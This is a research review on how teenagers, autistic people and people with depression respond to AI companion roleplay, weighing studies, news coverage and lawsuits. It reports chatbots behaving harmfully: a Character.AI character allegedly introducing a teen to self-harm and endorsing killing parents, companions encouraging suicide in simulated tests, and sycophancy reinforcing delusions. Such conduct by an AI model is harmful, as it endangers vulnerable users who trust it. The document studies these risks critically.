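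In most studies in the review, researchers sent a chatbot a single message they had written, and none of the studies examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. The studies therefore show how products respond to hints, not how often teenagers give them or what happens to the teenagers afterwards. Roleplay probably makes hints harder for a chatbot to recognize, because characters in fantasy stories often talk about eternity and going home. Missed hints would also endanger adults who speak indirectly, but they matter more for adolescents if adolescents speak this way more often.

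### Why news reports make adolescents look worse off

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles about 36 cases in which someone died or their mental health got worse after using a chatbot. The articles were in English or French, came from Google News searches, and appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. Where an article gave enough detail, the outcome was fatal in 19 of 21 entries about minors (90%) and 17 of 35 about adults (49%).

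Chung and colleagues' percentages are based on counts of news articles, so a death covered by five newspapers counts five times. They also leave out everyone who used a chatbot and never appeared in the news. The percentages therefore can't show that chatbots are about twice as likely to kill a teenager as an adult. Chung and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn that their percentages describe news coverage, not risk.

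News selection alone could produce the pattern. Suppose that 10 teenagers and 10 adults die after intense chatbot use, and 100 from each group go to hospital. The press covers all 10 teenage deaths but only one of the teenagers who went to hospital, because families and hospitals protect children's privacy. It covers five of the adult deaths and five of the adults who went to hospital, some of whom give interviews. In the news, 91% of the teenage cases are fatal, compared with 50% of the adult cases, even though the two groups had the same outcomes.

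Lawsuits probably strengthen this effect. Of the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A suit over a death gives reporters a named family, a written account of events and often chat transcripts, while a teenager who recovers usually leaves no public record. All 10 articles about Character.AI concerned minors, and eight of them reported a suicide. Only four of the 71 articles explicitly acknowledged another possible explanation for what happened.

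The finding has already been cited without some of its context. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists the review as "Case 13" in a table alongside doctors' reports on individual patients, with the remark that severe outcomes were "disproportionately reported among adolescents". "Reported" is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily take the sentence as a finding about adolescents.

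The articles are still useful as warnings, because they show that some chatbot conversations have preceded terrible outcomes and give investigators particular failures to look for. But they can't establish whether adolescents are more sensitive than adults.

### What would settle the matter

There is little direct evidence on how roleplay benefits or harms teenagers. Many American teenagers say they have practised skills with AI companions and then used those skills in real life, but nobody checked whether their conversations with other people improved. The students who credited Replika with halting their suicidal thoughts were all 18 or over. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that followed young chatbot users over time to see how use affects suicide risk or help-seeking.

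One proposed study would follow teenagers at high risk, such as those who have recently left hospital, and survey them briefly several times a day about their mood, any suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to. Participants could also share their chatbot transcripts. Researchers could then compare each teenager's mood after a hostile line with their mood on other days, which avoids comparing lonely teenagers with happy ones. The surveys could also detect benefits, such as whether a teenager who rehearses an apology with a character goes on to make it.

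Such a study would have to include adults to show anything specific to adolescence. It would also need an accompanying experiment, because a teenager's bad mood may provoke a character into saying something nasty rather than result from it. Researchers could have teenagers and adults play sailors under a chatbot captain, who picks half of them at random for a treasure hunt and tells the rest that he would rather take someone else. Everyone would rate their mood straight away and again the next day, and the researchers would explain at the end that the choice was random. The rejection is mild enough to be ethical, though teenagers already in crisis should not take part.

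Suppose the diaries show that teenagers meet six hostile lines a week and adults meet two, but the captain's rejection in the experiment lowers both groups' mood by one point. Teenagers would then be more exposed but not more sensitive, and a less hostile product would help them most. If the rejection lowered teenagers' mood by three points and adults' by one, teenagers would be more sensitive, and even an occasional cruel line would affect them more. If both groups felt equally bad at first, but the feeling lasted until the next day only in teenagers who had told nobody, a parent who knows about the captain might do more good than a change to his script.

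## How autistic people take pretend and non-literal speech

Confusion about fiction is an unlikely reason for teenagers to be at risk, but it is the usual reason people give for worrying about autistic users, who have a reputation for taking words literally. Autism is a lifelong developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from differences in social communication together with repetitive behaviour or intense interests. It varies so much that some autistic adults speak very little while others write novels.

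The worry about autistic users conflates three abilities. Suppose an AI playing a ship's captain tells the user, whose deckhand character has just dropped the mainsail, "Well, aren't you a treasure." The user has to know that the captain is pretend, recognize that "treasure" isn't literal and the compliment is an insult, and judge whether the speaker is teasing or being cruel. A user who follows the game could still miss the insult, or recognize it without knowing whether it was friendly.

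### Knowing that it is pretend

The idea that autism affects pretence itself comes from a theory that the psychologist Alan Leslie proposed in 1987. Leslie asked how a toddler can watch their mother talk into a banana without coming to believe that bananas are telephones. Small children are still learning what bananas are, and if they stored every pretence as fact, they would soon have many false beliefs. Leslie proposed that the mind copies the thought "this is a telephone" and keeps the copy separate from what the child believes to be true, which he called decoupling. The mind then links the copy to a person and an attitude, forming the thought "Mother is pretending that this banana is a telephone."

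With "believing" in place of "pretending", the same structure lets a child represent someone else's mistaken belief. Leslie therefore saw pretence as an early sign of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want or feel. This explained why autistic children pretended less than other children and why they did badly on a test that Leslie had run with Simon Baron-Cohen and Uta Frith in 1985. In that test, a doll called Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and another doll moves it while she is out. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children said that Sally would look where the marble really was, though she couldn't have known it had moved. Most of a comparison group with Down syndrome answered correctly.

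If autistic people couldn't decouple, they would have trouble with the pretence frame itself and might take any in-character statement as fact. The theory predicts that autistic children will not only pretend less but also fail to understand other people's pretending. They do tend to pretend less when left alone with toys, but Vicky Lewis and Jill Boucher found in 1988 that the difference shrinks or disappears when an adult prompts them. Two studies from 1994 cast doubt on the prediction about understanding. In one, Robert Kavanaugh and Paul Harris acted out pretend changes to toys, such as getting one wet with imaginary tea, and asked children to pick the picture that showed how the toy now looked in the game. Autistic children could generally do it. In the other, Christopher Jarrold and his colleagues found that autistic children understood pretend actions about as well as other children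 with similar language ability.

A defender of Leslie could argue that a child who pretends on request may only be working out what the adult wants. That is a fair objection to the evidence from prompted play, but a weaker one to the evidence from the pictures, because a child has to imagine the tea to know that the toy is wet. These studies were small and included only children with enough language to follow the instructions. Even so, they suggest that autistic children differ from other children more in how often they start pretending than in how well they understand pretence. It is unclear whether they start less often because they find it harder to think of something to pretend, because they enjoy it less, or for some other reason.

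AI roleplay is closer to prompted play, since the chatbot narrates and keeps supplying the next event. Imaginary companions are a harder test because a child has to invent one unprompted. For a 2018 study, Paige Davis and her colleagues surveyed the parents of 215 children, about half of them autistic. Fewer of the autistic children had an imaginary companion, but those who did played with it in much the same way as other children did.

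Many autistic adults seek out invented worlds. Elizabeth Fein, a psychologist and anthropologist, described in 2015 how young autistic people flourished in live-action role-play. In a 2024 study by Gray Atherton and her colleagues, a small group of autistic adults played Dungeons & Dragons online over six weeks. Some said afterwards that they had taken traits of their characters into their own lives. This carry-over was apparently welcome, and it occurred in people who knew they were playing. These volunteers aren't a representative sample, but people who choose AI roleplay probably resemble them.

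Many autistic people report that their imagination works differently. Nuber, Jacob and colleagues (2018), in *Attenuated impression of irony created by the mismatch of verbal and nonverbal*, gave 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults a standard questionnaire on autistic traits. On its imagination questions, where a higher score means more difficulty, the autistic adults averaged 7 out of 10 and the non-autistic adults 2. One item on the questionnaire is about how easily people can picture the characters in a story, but having trouble picturing a character doesn't mean believing that the character is real.

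### Metaphors and vocabulary

Understanding "treasure" requires pragmatic language, the use of context to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Autistic people as a group find this harder, and researchers disagree about why.

Kalandadze, Braeken and colleagues (2021), in *Metaphor Comprehension in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, tested 28 autistic and 31 non-autistic Norwegians aged 10 to 16, all fluent speakers. Each participant heard 48 short passages and chose what a sentence in each meant. Half the sentences were metaphors and half used the same words literally. For example, "bear" meant a big strong man in one passage and an animal in another. If the autistic participants were simply literal-minded, they should have matched the others on the literal sentences and done worse on the metaphors.

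Instead, the autistic participants scored somewhat lower on both, getting about 20 of the 24 literal sentences right, against 23 for the non-autistic group, and about 15 of the metaphors, against 18. Metaphors were harder for both groups, by about the same amount. Among participants of the same age and non-verbal ability, the odds of a correct answer were 3.5 times lower for an autistic participant. When Kalandadze and colleagues also accounted for how well each person could define words, the difference fell to about twofold and was no longer statistically significant. With so few participants, the true remaining difference could be zero or fairly large. The groups also differed in their mix of boys and girls, with 25 boys among the 28 autistic participants and 22 girls among the 31 others.

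Larger bodies of evidence differ on how fully language ability explains autistic people's difficulty with figurative speech. Mashal and Lellouche (2024), in *How Does Understanding of Social Situations and Other's Intention Contribute to Idiom*, cite a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in understanding figurative speech between autistic and non-autistic people matched on language, particularly vocabulary and grammar. But de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Communication in Autistic Adults*, a review of recent research, conclude that autistic people still find it harder to use context to work out meaning, even after accounting for general language ability. They describe autistic adults as at least as good as others at learning new words, but less comfortable extending a word's meaning in an unfamiliar way. Both findings could hold if vocabulary explains most of the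 difficulty with familiar metaphors and something else explains the difficulty with new or loosely implied meanings.

If an autistic user misunderstands the captain because they know fewer words, a non-autistic user with the same vocabulary will misunderstand him too, so an autism diagnosis is a poor way for a companion company to identify either of them.

How well autistic people understand figurative language also depends on the setting. *Opening New Worlds of Meaning* (Skogli-Christensen, Lefstad and colleagues, 2025) reviews seven studies that taught figurative language to autistic children and teenagers. The learners improved on the expressions they practised. Those taught metaphors or sarcasm could often understand new examples too, but those taught idioms mostly couldn't. The review also describes a consistent difference between structured and spontaneous conversation. A child who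 understands a metaphor in a multiple-choice test may miss the same one in fast talk at break time. Because roleplay is spontaneous, test scores may overstate how well some autistic users understand figurative language in it. But typed roleplay lets the user reread a line and wait before answering, which playground talk doesn't.

Autistic people's own use of metaphor also counts against their reputation for literalness. Paris, Lodestone and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdowns Are Like You’re Stuck on the Blue Screen of Death*, analysed what 50 autistic adults had written about shutdowns, episodes in which stress leaves a person unable to speak or act. They found 98 metaphorical words and phrases, including ones about freezing, computer crashes and playing a role. Producing a metaphor with time to think is easier than understanding someone else's, but these findings make it hard to believe that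 such language is foreign to autistic people. One autistic adult quoted by de Marchena and colleagues had memorised so many idioms that they could "instantly translate them".

### Irony, and what happens to it in text

Irony is harder to understand than metaphor because the listener has to work out the speaker's attitude. Mashal and Lellouche found that 28 autistic children aged 8 to 11 understood both irony and idioms less well than 30 non-autistic children, although the autistic children also had smaller vocabularies. The ability to infer a speaker's intention helped predict who understood irony, beyond what the other abilities tested could predict, but it did not help predict who understood idioms.

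An experiment by Nuber and colleagues shows how small the difference can be among adults. They matched their two groups on age, gender and education, and showed each person 120 video clips lasting about a second and a half. In each clip an actor said something like "I feel great" or "I feel awful" with a happy, neutral or angry face and voice, so the words and the manner sometimes matched and sometimes clashed. Participants then chose whether the speaker was happy, angry, ironic or ambivalent.

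When an actor's words and manner clashed, the autistic adults chose "ironic" only slightly less often than the non-autistic adults (23% versus 28% of the time). Both groups chose it far less often when the two matched. Nobody had told the actors to be ironic, so there was no right answer, and the experiment measured how readily people hear irony, not how accurately they detect it. The autistic adults averaged 114 on a vocabulary-based intelligence test, compared with a general average of 100, so the result is weak evidence about autistic people with more limited language.

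Typed roleplay removes facial expressions and tone of voice for every user, autistic or not. In 2005 Justin Kruger and his colleagues had people send one another sarcastic and serious statements. People who heard the statements in a voice recording could usually tell which were sarcastic, but those who read them in an email did little better than guessing, which the senders had not expected. A non-autistic user may therefore misread the captain's "treasure" too. Text might even narrow the gap between autistic and non-autistic users, since it removes cues that some autistic people find exhausting to process. De Marchena and colleagues quote one autistic person who told researchers that reading body language was less a matter of "can/cannot" than of doing it differently and getting more tired.

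### Whether the speaker means well

A listener can understand a sentence and still misjudge the person who said it. Mashal and Lellouche tested whether children could infer intentions from short stories in which a character drops a hint. In one, Karen, whose birthday is coming up, tells her father that she loves animals, especially dogs. The autistic children were less likely than the others to work out what such characters wanted. Autistic adults may also find deception harder to spot. In 2018, David Williams and his colleagues found that they were less accurate than non-autistic adults at telling which people on film were lying.

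These findings deserve more concern than the ones on metaphor. When a companion claims to be a real woman in an office, its language is literal, and the user's difficulty is deciding whether to trust it. But judging a hint about a dog or a liar's face is very different from judging a chatbot's claims, so these findings don't establish that autistic users believe such claims more often.

Another criticism of tests like these is that they count only autistic people's mistakes in understanding others. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, described the "double empathy problem": autistic people often misread non-autistic people, but non-autistic people misread autistic people too. Modirrousta and Harris (2024), in *Parental strategies to promote theory of mind development in autistic children*, note that many autistic scientists reject the older account, in which autistic people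 have a deficit in theory of mind, partly because it encourages discrimination.

Milton's argument has fair support. According to de Marchena and colleagues, non-autistic people struggle to judge what autistic people are thinking, and autistic people build rapport more easily with one another. Non-autistic pairs have better rapport when they make more eye contact and small noises of agreement, while autistic pairs have better rapport with less of both. However, the argument only explains why misunderstandings happen, and a user who misjudges a cruel speaker may get hurt whether or not the speaker would also have misjudged them.

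A chatbot misreading an autistic user could be more dangerous than the user misreading the chatbot. An autistic user playing a deckhand in a storm may type "I don't want to do this now" as a plain request to stop. The chatbot may treat it as the deckhand's line and have the captain shout at him. de Marchena and colleagues also observe that autistic people often consider it polite to ask what someone meant, and that non-autistic people can mistake the question for a challenge. Asking "did you mean that?" works well with a friend who is playing a pirate, but a chatbot may stay in role and say yes.

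### What nobody has tested

No published study appears to have tested how autistic people respond to in-character statements from an AI. The closest is *Can I be More Social with a Chatbot?* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2024), a small study of an older chatbot. The researchers had six autistic and six non-autistic adults chat for one to four weeks with Kuki, which has the persona of an 18-year-old woman from Leeds. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and the researchers analysed more than 16,000 messages along with interviews and questionnaires.

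The non-autistic participants kept testing what the chatbot Kuki could do. The autistic participants trusted Kuki more, wanted deeper conversations and expected empathy from it, but they showed no sign of developing a relationship with it. Greater trust could make a harmful line more believable, and expecting empathy could make it more hurtful. With six people in each group, the study can only suggest these possibilities. Kuki's makers had also written its system by hand over about 20 years, so it was far less convincing than today's companions. Xygkou and colleagues did not set out to test how participants reacted to unkind remarks.

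A proper test could adapt the experiment proposed for adults, in which a chatbot makes the same remark in or out of character. It would compare autistic and non-autistic people with similar vocabularies, and the chatbot would criticise them mildly, speaking plainly to some and ironically to others. Researchers would need to ask participants separately whether the remark was part of the game, what it meant and whether the chatbot meant it unkindly, because a single score wouldn't show which of these they had misread. They would also have to measure depression, which is more common among autistic people than in the general population, or they might attribute an effect of low mood to autism. Some participants should be able to step out of the story and ask what the chatbot meant. Giving some of them a plain answer and others an in-character one would show whether the plain answer helps both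 autistic and non-autistic people.

Such a study would also have to recruit people whom most autism research leaves out, above all people with intellectual disability. de Marchena and colleagues call this a major limitation of the field. In two groups of autistic people followed from childhood to adulthood, 35% and 46% spoke few words or none. Even among autistic adults with enough language to fill in questionnaires, 46% screened positive for a developmental language disorder in the reviewers' own research. The experiments on metaphor and irony included only fluent speakers, and Kalandadze and colleagues had to drop one autistic participant who found the tasks too difficult. Modirrousta and Harris point out that autism research also includes few children of colour.

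The autistic people missing from these studies may still use chatbots. Someone who speaks very little may type or use pictures to communicate, and companions with a voice mode don't require reading. If vocabulary matters as much as the metaphor studies suggest, autistic people with intellectual disability may be the most likely to misunderstand a character, but there is almost no evidence about them.

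### What autistic people do with companions

Most research on how autistic people use chatbots covers companionship and help with communication, and very little covers fiction. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism from Reddit, X and Tumblr. Autistic users described using ChatGPT to start tasks that had paralysed them, calm down when overwhelmed and soften blunt emails to colleagues. Some pasted in confusing messages and asked about the sender's motives. The chatbot's reliability matters in these cases because users were relying on it to judge whether another person meant well.

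The same posts also describe drawbacks. One user came to feel unable to send an email without ChatGPT and called the result "the ultimate masking" (masking is the tiring work of hiding autistic traits to fit in). Ma and colleagues also warn that ChatGPT's tendency to agree can reinforce delusional thinking, and they suggest that users who interpret language literally are at greater risk. The posts they quote don't really support this. In most of them, autistic users sensibly warn one another that ChatGPT agrees with everybody and shouldn't be diagnosing anyone.

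Elías López, a data analyst from Mexico City who learned at 30 that he was autistic, uses Paradot, a companion app that describes its characters as having emotions and consciousness. In Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, he calls it a training ground where he feels safe. He practised telling people that he is autistic, and found that they reacted better than he had feared. He sometimes feels attracted to a character, but says its predictable replies soon break the illusion. López, who wrote long science-fiction stories as a child, seems to keep track of what is pretend, though he complains that the characters say yes to everything.

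Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* describes a randomised trial with 30 participants. Half used a chatbot called Noora for four weeks to practise empathetic replies, and the other half had no training. Dolan (2026), in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, reports that two studies of Noora suggest short, regular sessions can improve conversation with people. But Noora is a tutor, and its developers did not let it make up the statements that users had to respond to, so these results are not evidence that a companion chatbot free to say anything would help in the same way.

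Attachment can cause a different kind of harm. Hollis (2026), in *Tinged with Heartbreak*, followed Andrea, an autistic businesswoman who described her Replika companion, Xander, as her first real friendship in decades. He communicated in writing, which she preferred, and with him she could drop the social scripts she kept up at work. Then an update changed his manner, memory and gender. Andrea grieved, hid her crying from her husband and kept paying for the subscription. Her grief didn't come from a cruel statement, and a warning that Xander was fictional would not have helped, because she was grieving the loss of his company.

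It is unclear whether autistic people are especially prone to emotional attachment to chatbots. Suriano, Fabio and Plebe (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Social Anxiety in Emotional Attachment to AI Chatbots*, surveyed 286 young Italian adults who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Those with more autistic traits were slightly more attached to it, but the traits accounted for only about 3% of the variation in attachment (a correlation of 0.18). The survey measured autistic traits in the general population, not diagnosed autism.

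Loneliness may matter more than any difference in understanding. The abstract of *Can Chatbot Companions Alleviate Loneliness in Autistic Users?* says autistic adults' high rates of loneliness often come from unaccommodating surroundings, not from a lack of interest in people. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, a 2026 study of YouTube comments, found people who defended AI companionship by saying they were neurodivergent and had been excluded all their lives. Nobody could verify their stories, but they fit the other accounts. A lonely autistic adult, like a lonely child, may have more exposure and less support, even without taking speech unusually literally. Telling the chatbot about a diagnosis doesn't reliably help either, because models then give more cautious and stereotyped advice, according to Petrova's *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical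 advice* (2026).

### The Texas lawsuit

In December 2024 two Texas families sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google in federal court. One of the children, J.F., was 17, and the complaint described him as having high-functioning autism. It alleged that he began using the app at about 15 without his parents' knowledge, and that he then withdrew to his room, lost weight, had panic attacks and became violent when his parents limited his screen time. It also alleged that one character introduced him to self-harm, and that another, when he complained about the limits, replied that it could understand why some children kill their parents.

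His mother told the US Senate in September 2025 that he was living in a residential treatment centre and that the company had pushed the family into private arbitration. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle with families in Texas and elsewhere, so no jury decided whether the chats caused his decline.

None of these allegations depends on J.F. misunderstanding a metaphor or thinking that a character was a person. The reply about parents was offensive in its plain meaning, and it sided with an angry teenager against the people trying to help him. A non-autistic 17-year-old in the same quarrel might have welcomed it just as much. J.F.'s autism may have mattered, perhaps because he had fewer friends to complain to, but the case gives no way to separate its effect from that of his age or distress.

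According to Roose, Sewell Setzer was also diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child. Clinicians now class Asperger's as autism, so two of the best-known lawsuits against Character.AI concern autistic teenagers. Investigators therefore have good reason to record autism in such cases, but nobody knows how many autistic teenagers use these products, or whether two cases are more than chance would produce.

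## How people with depression take a character's hostile or hopeless lines

Depression is low mood or loss of interest that lasts for weeks, along with symptoms such as poor sleep, tiredness and feelings of worthlessness. There is no good evidence that it makes people mistake stories for facts, except in the minority whose depression is severe enough to cause delusions. People with depression generally know as well as anyone that a roleplay character isn't real.

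A character's line can match what a user with depression already thinks. If a ship's captain tells a deckhand "Nobody would miss you", most users hear an insult to the deckhand, but a user with depression may have had the same thought about themselves. Knowing that the line is fiction is little help to someone who already believes it, because the line still reminds them of the thought. The same applies to hopeless lines that insult nobody, such as a shipwrecked sailor's remark that there is no point in going on.

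### Words that fit

Psychologists use a memory task to study how people see themselves. In the version used in *Anxiety and Depressive Symptom Trajectories in Adolescence*, a word such as "attractive" or "unhappy" appears on a screen for a fifth of a second, followed by the question "Describes me?" Teenagers answer yes or no to 22 positive and 22 negative words, then solve three easy maths problems. Then, without warning, they get three minutes to type every word they can remember.

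The researchers count only the words that a person accepted and remembered. They subtract the number of positive words from the number of negative ones and divide by the total. Someone who remembers two negative and eight positive words scores −0.6, while someone who remembers six negative and four positive scores +0.2.

*Disrupted self-referential processing and empathy-based interventions in mental disorders* describes a large study by Dainer-Best and colleagues in which adults with depression accepted more negative words and fewer positive words as descriptions of themselves than other adults did. People usually remember positive words better when the words are about themselves, and this advantage was smaller in the participants with depression.

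People with depression accept more negative words as self-descriptions partly because the words are accurate, since "unhappy" does describe many of them. The memory score can also mislead, because a person who accepts 12 negative and six positive words and remembers half of each scores +0.33 despite remembering both kinds equally well. Stronger evidence for a bias comes from people who have recovered. *Evaluating the relative predictive validity of measures of self-referential processing* cites findings that difficulty in rejecting negative words can persist into remission, and that a negative bias is linked to a higher risk of another episode. Some sensitivity may therefore remain after the depression has lifted.

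The words in this task resemble a character's lines in that nobody means them. A computer takes "unhappy" from a list, and the participant decides whether it applies to them. People with depression also tend to recall negative material more easily, particularly from their own lives, as *Affective Enhancement of Working Memory Is Maintained in Depression* points out. An AI companion that stores what a user said about a failed exam can bring up that kind of material.

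What the user thinks about after the line also matters. In 1993 Susan Nolen-Hoeksema and Jannay Morrow asked people with and without depressed mood to spend eight minutes either thinking about their feelings or picturing neutral things such as places and objects. Thinking about their feelings made the people with depressed mood feel worse, and picturing neutral things made them feel better. Neither task had much effect on the mood of the other participants. Ruminating on the captain's line could therefore keep a depressed user upset for an evening, when another user would forget it by the next scene. The roleplay itself might also distract the user from the line if the story moves on.

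None of this describes everyone with depression. *Transdiagnostic clustering of self-schema from self-referential judgements* stresses how much the condition varies in its causes, symptoms and course. Two people with the same diagnosis may see themselves very differently, and one of them may enjoy roleplay with a rude character.

### A rejection that everyone knew was fake

*It still hurts* (2015), by David Hsu and his colleagues, reports an experiment on how people with depression respond to rejection they know isn't real. The researchers recruited 17 adults with major depression who weren't taking medication for it, and 18 adults without depression. Participants looked through hundreds of dating profiles and chose the people they found most attractive. Later, in a brain scanner, they learned that some of these people were interested in them and others weren't. The researchers had told them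 beforehand that the profiles, rejections and acceptances were invented.

The rejections still hurt, and the pain lasted longer in the people with depression, according to a news article from the University of Michigan's Depression Center. They also released less of the brain's natural pain-dampening opioids in areas that regulate stress, mood and motivation. Acceptance made both groups happy, but the feeling faded quickly in the people with depression, and only the group without depression reported wanting to connect with people afterwards.

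This is good evidence that knowing a rejection is fake doesn't stop it from hurting. It doesn't show that the knowledge protects people with depression less than others, because nobody in the study believed the rejections were real. Real rejections might have hurt both groups twice as much, which would mean the knowledge protected both equally. The simplest reading is that people with depression are more sensitive to rejection in general, including pretend rejection.

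The brain findings are less certain. In a similar task with women, *Dissociable Neural Responses to Monetary and Social Gain and Loss* found that rejection activated the right anterior insula in participants with depression but not in the others. The researchers had chosen this region in advance, but a direct comparison of the two groups showed no statistically significant difference. Both studies looked for differences between people who vary a great deal.

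Repetition may matter more than any single remark. PsyPost's *Teenage girls with depression show altered brain responses to repeated social rejection* describes an experiment in which virtual peers repeatedly rejected girls. The amygdala, a brain region that responds to threats, gradually reacted less in girls without depression, including those at risk of it, but kept reacting in girls with depression. If adults respond the same way, a user may get used to a rude character when well but not when depressed. However, a brain response doesn't necessarily show how someone feels, and the participants were all teenagers.

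### Suicide in films and television

The most serious concern about hopeless lines is that they could push someone towards suicide. In tests with simulated users, some AI companions encouraged suicide, but the tests did not show how people with depression respond to such encouragement. The largest body of related evidence is about television, so it is only indirectly relevant.

Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, found 12 studies that compared the number of suicides or suicide attempts before and after a fictional portrayal. Six counted suicides and six counted attempts. Only two of each were good enough for the main analysis:

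| Outcome | Change in the two better studies | Change in all six studies |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides | 18% more (95% confidence interval: 9% to 27% more) | 18% more (0% to 40% more) |
| Suicide attempts | 33% more (16% fewer to 109% more) | 25% more (7% to 47% more) |

An 18% increase means about 118 deaths for every 100 that the earlier trend predicted. Both of the better studies of suicides were about young people and the same programme, *13 Reasons Why*, a 2017 Netflix series about a 17-year-old girl's suicide. One used American data and the other Canadian, and members of Niederkrotenthaler's team had led both. The result is therefore weak evidence about fiction in general, although it is strong evidence about this series.

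The studies also counted deaths in whole populations, so nobody knows whether the people who died had watched anything. Only three of the 12 studies date from this century. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs that studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. An earlier meta-analysis found no imitation effect, but Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues criticise it for combining very different kinds of study.

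Fictional suicides seem to be less dangerous than news of real ones. Domaradzki (2021) reviewed 108 papers in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* and described one analysis in which studies of real suicides were about four times as likely to find imitation as studies of fictional ones. Knowing that a death is invented may protect some viewers. But news stories about suicide are often about celebrities the public already admires, and that admiration could also explain part of the difference.

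Very little of this research separates viewers by depressive symptoms. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of research on *13 Reasons Why*, found 13 publications in which researchers asked viewers about suicide-related effects. Only two used clinical samples. Some viewers said the series had helped them understand depression or talk to their parents about suicide.

Even a study that did separate viewers would be complicated by people choosing what they watch. *Associations between Film Preferences and Risk Factors for Suicide* explains that viewers may pick films to improve or maintain their mood. If people who feel hopeless choose hopeless films, a survey will find hopelessness among those films' viewers whether or not the films contribute to it.

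Stories about people who cope with a crisis may also reduce suicidal thoughts. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who gets through a suicidal crisis after three boys talk to him. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite studies that suggest this effect. One was a randomised trial in people who had recently had suicidal thoughts or made an attempt, although it tested awareness materials, not drama. Domaradzki found only four studies with a protective effect. In those studies, the effect followed newspaper strikes or new reporting guidelines, so they show a benefit from less or better coverage, not from stories of coping.

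A writer could reasonably let the shipwrecked sailor despair and then accept help, and the scene might be better for it. But television research can't show how much this would matter in AI roleplay, where the user can be invited to join the character, as in the Setzer case.

### Two weeks with a character

The most direct evidence comes from *Beyond Her*, in which Zehang Deng and colleagues studied adults in Australia who already used roleplay companions, starting with 16 interviews. One woman had gone to a character to vent, but its increasingly harsh replies made her angrier. She said the character stayed "in my head" and made her more likely to answer real people bluntly when they crossed a line. Another user was feeling down and chose a character to match her mood, much as the film researchers suspected viewers might.

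In the main study, 102 adults spent a week using a website that Deng and colleagues had built with GPT-4.1 and 500 popular characters from Character.AI. They chatted for about ten minutes a day and reported their mood with emoji at the start, after five minutes and after ten. They then went a week without the site. They filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-question measure of depressive symptoms, before the study and at the end of each week.

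The researchers used the first questionnaires to sort participants into four profiles by depression, loneliness and social anxiety, which are internalizing problems (distress directed inward). A computer program screened all 17,305 exchanges for harassment, hate, self-harm, sex and violence, and two researchers checked what it flagged.

| Profile | People | Symptoms at the start | Flagged exchanges | Flagged for self-harm | Depression score over two weeks |
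|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | Low on all three | 24% | 0.4% | No clear change |
| Anxiety-Dominant | 12 | High anxiety, moderate loneliness, low depression | 6% | 0.1% | No clear change |
| Mild Distress | 10 | High anxiety and loneliness, moderate depression | 11% | 0.4% | Fell |
| Comorbid Risk | 23 | High on all three | 9% | 0.6% | Fell |

Mood rose during the average session in every group, though not reliably in the Anxiety-Dominant one. Deng and colleagues also report that mood declined at some point during the week in each of the three distressed groups, but the evidence for this is weak. Their appendix lists trends over 41 overlapping stretches of days, and only two are statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. Both are in the Anxiety-Dominant group.

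Mentors and supportive friends raised mood in all four groups, and on average so did antagonists, the characters who provoke and confront the user. In the Comorbid Risk group, which had the highest depression scores, mood rose by 0.31 points with an antagonist and fell by 0.12 points with a romantic companion. That was the only fall in any group, and it was small enough to be chance. A hostile character may therefore worry observers more than a romantic one and still be better for the user's mood. But participants picked their own characters, and average mood can rise even if one line hurt someone. With 10 or 12 people spread over four types of role, there were also very few in each.

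Greater exposure to flagged exchanges did not mean greater sensitivity to them in this study. The Healthy group had about 39 flagged exchanges per person, compared with about 15 in the Comorbid Risk group, yet the Healthy group's mood was the highest and steadiest. A safety team that counted flagged exchanges to find vulnerable users would have picked out the people who were doing best. Self-harm was the exception. It was slightly more common in the Comorbid Risk group, but there were only 26 such exchanges, and one or two people could have produced them.

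A flag is also a poor measure of harm. The screening covered what the user wrote as well as what the character wrote, so a user who enjoys describing sword fights will be flagged often. It flagged one exchange as harassment because the user and a superhero had joked about "fat cats". In another, a user from the Comorbid Risk group asked Walter White, the drug maker in the television series *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and he chose death. The answer was hopeless but in character, and although the user had high depression scores, their mood was the same before and after. One exchange proves nothing, but this one illustrates how a user might take a hopeless line as being only about the character.

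### The rebound that may not exist

Deng and colleagues conclude that roleplay companions give short-term relief but mask a longer-term decline. The evidence for the decline comes mainly from the Mild Distress group, whose depression scores fell during the week of chatting and reportedly rose again the week after.

The statistics for this rise are inconsistent. The paper gives a Z of 1.05, which measures how strongly the scores trended upwards, and a p of 0.040, the probability of a trend at least that strong if nothing had really changed. But a Z of 1.05 should give a p of about 0.29, which is far from significant. The appendix repeats the same pair of numbers, although another table there correctly matches a Z of 1.04 with a p of 0.296. Either the Z or the p must be wrong. If the p is wrong, there was no reliable rebound. Even if the Z is wrong instead, the finding rests on ten people.

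Over the full two weeks, depression scores fell in both the Mild Distress group (p = 0.036) and the Comorbid Risk group (p = 0.001), but this isn't safe evidence that the companions helped. People who score high on a symptom questionnaire tend to score lower the next time, whatever they do in between, because some of them first filled it in during a bad week. The researchers formed the groups from the first scores, so the highest scores were likely to fall. A control group that did something else for a week would have shown how much of the fall was due to this, but the study had none.

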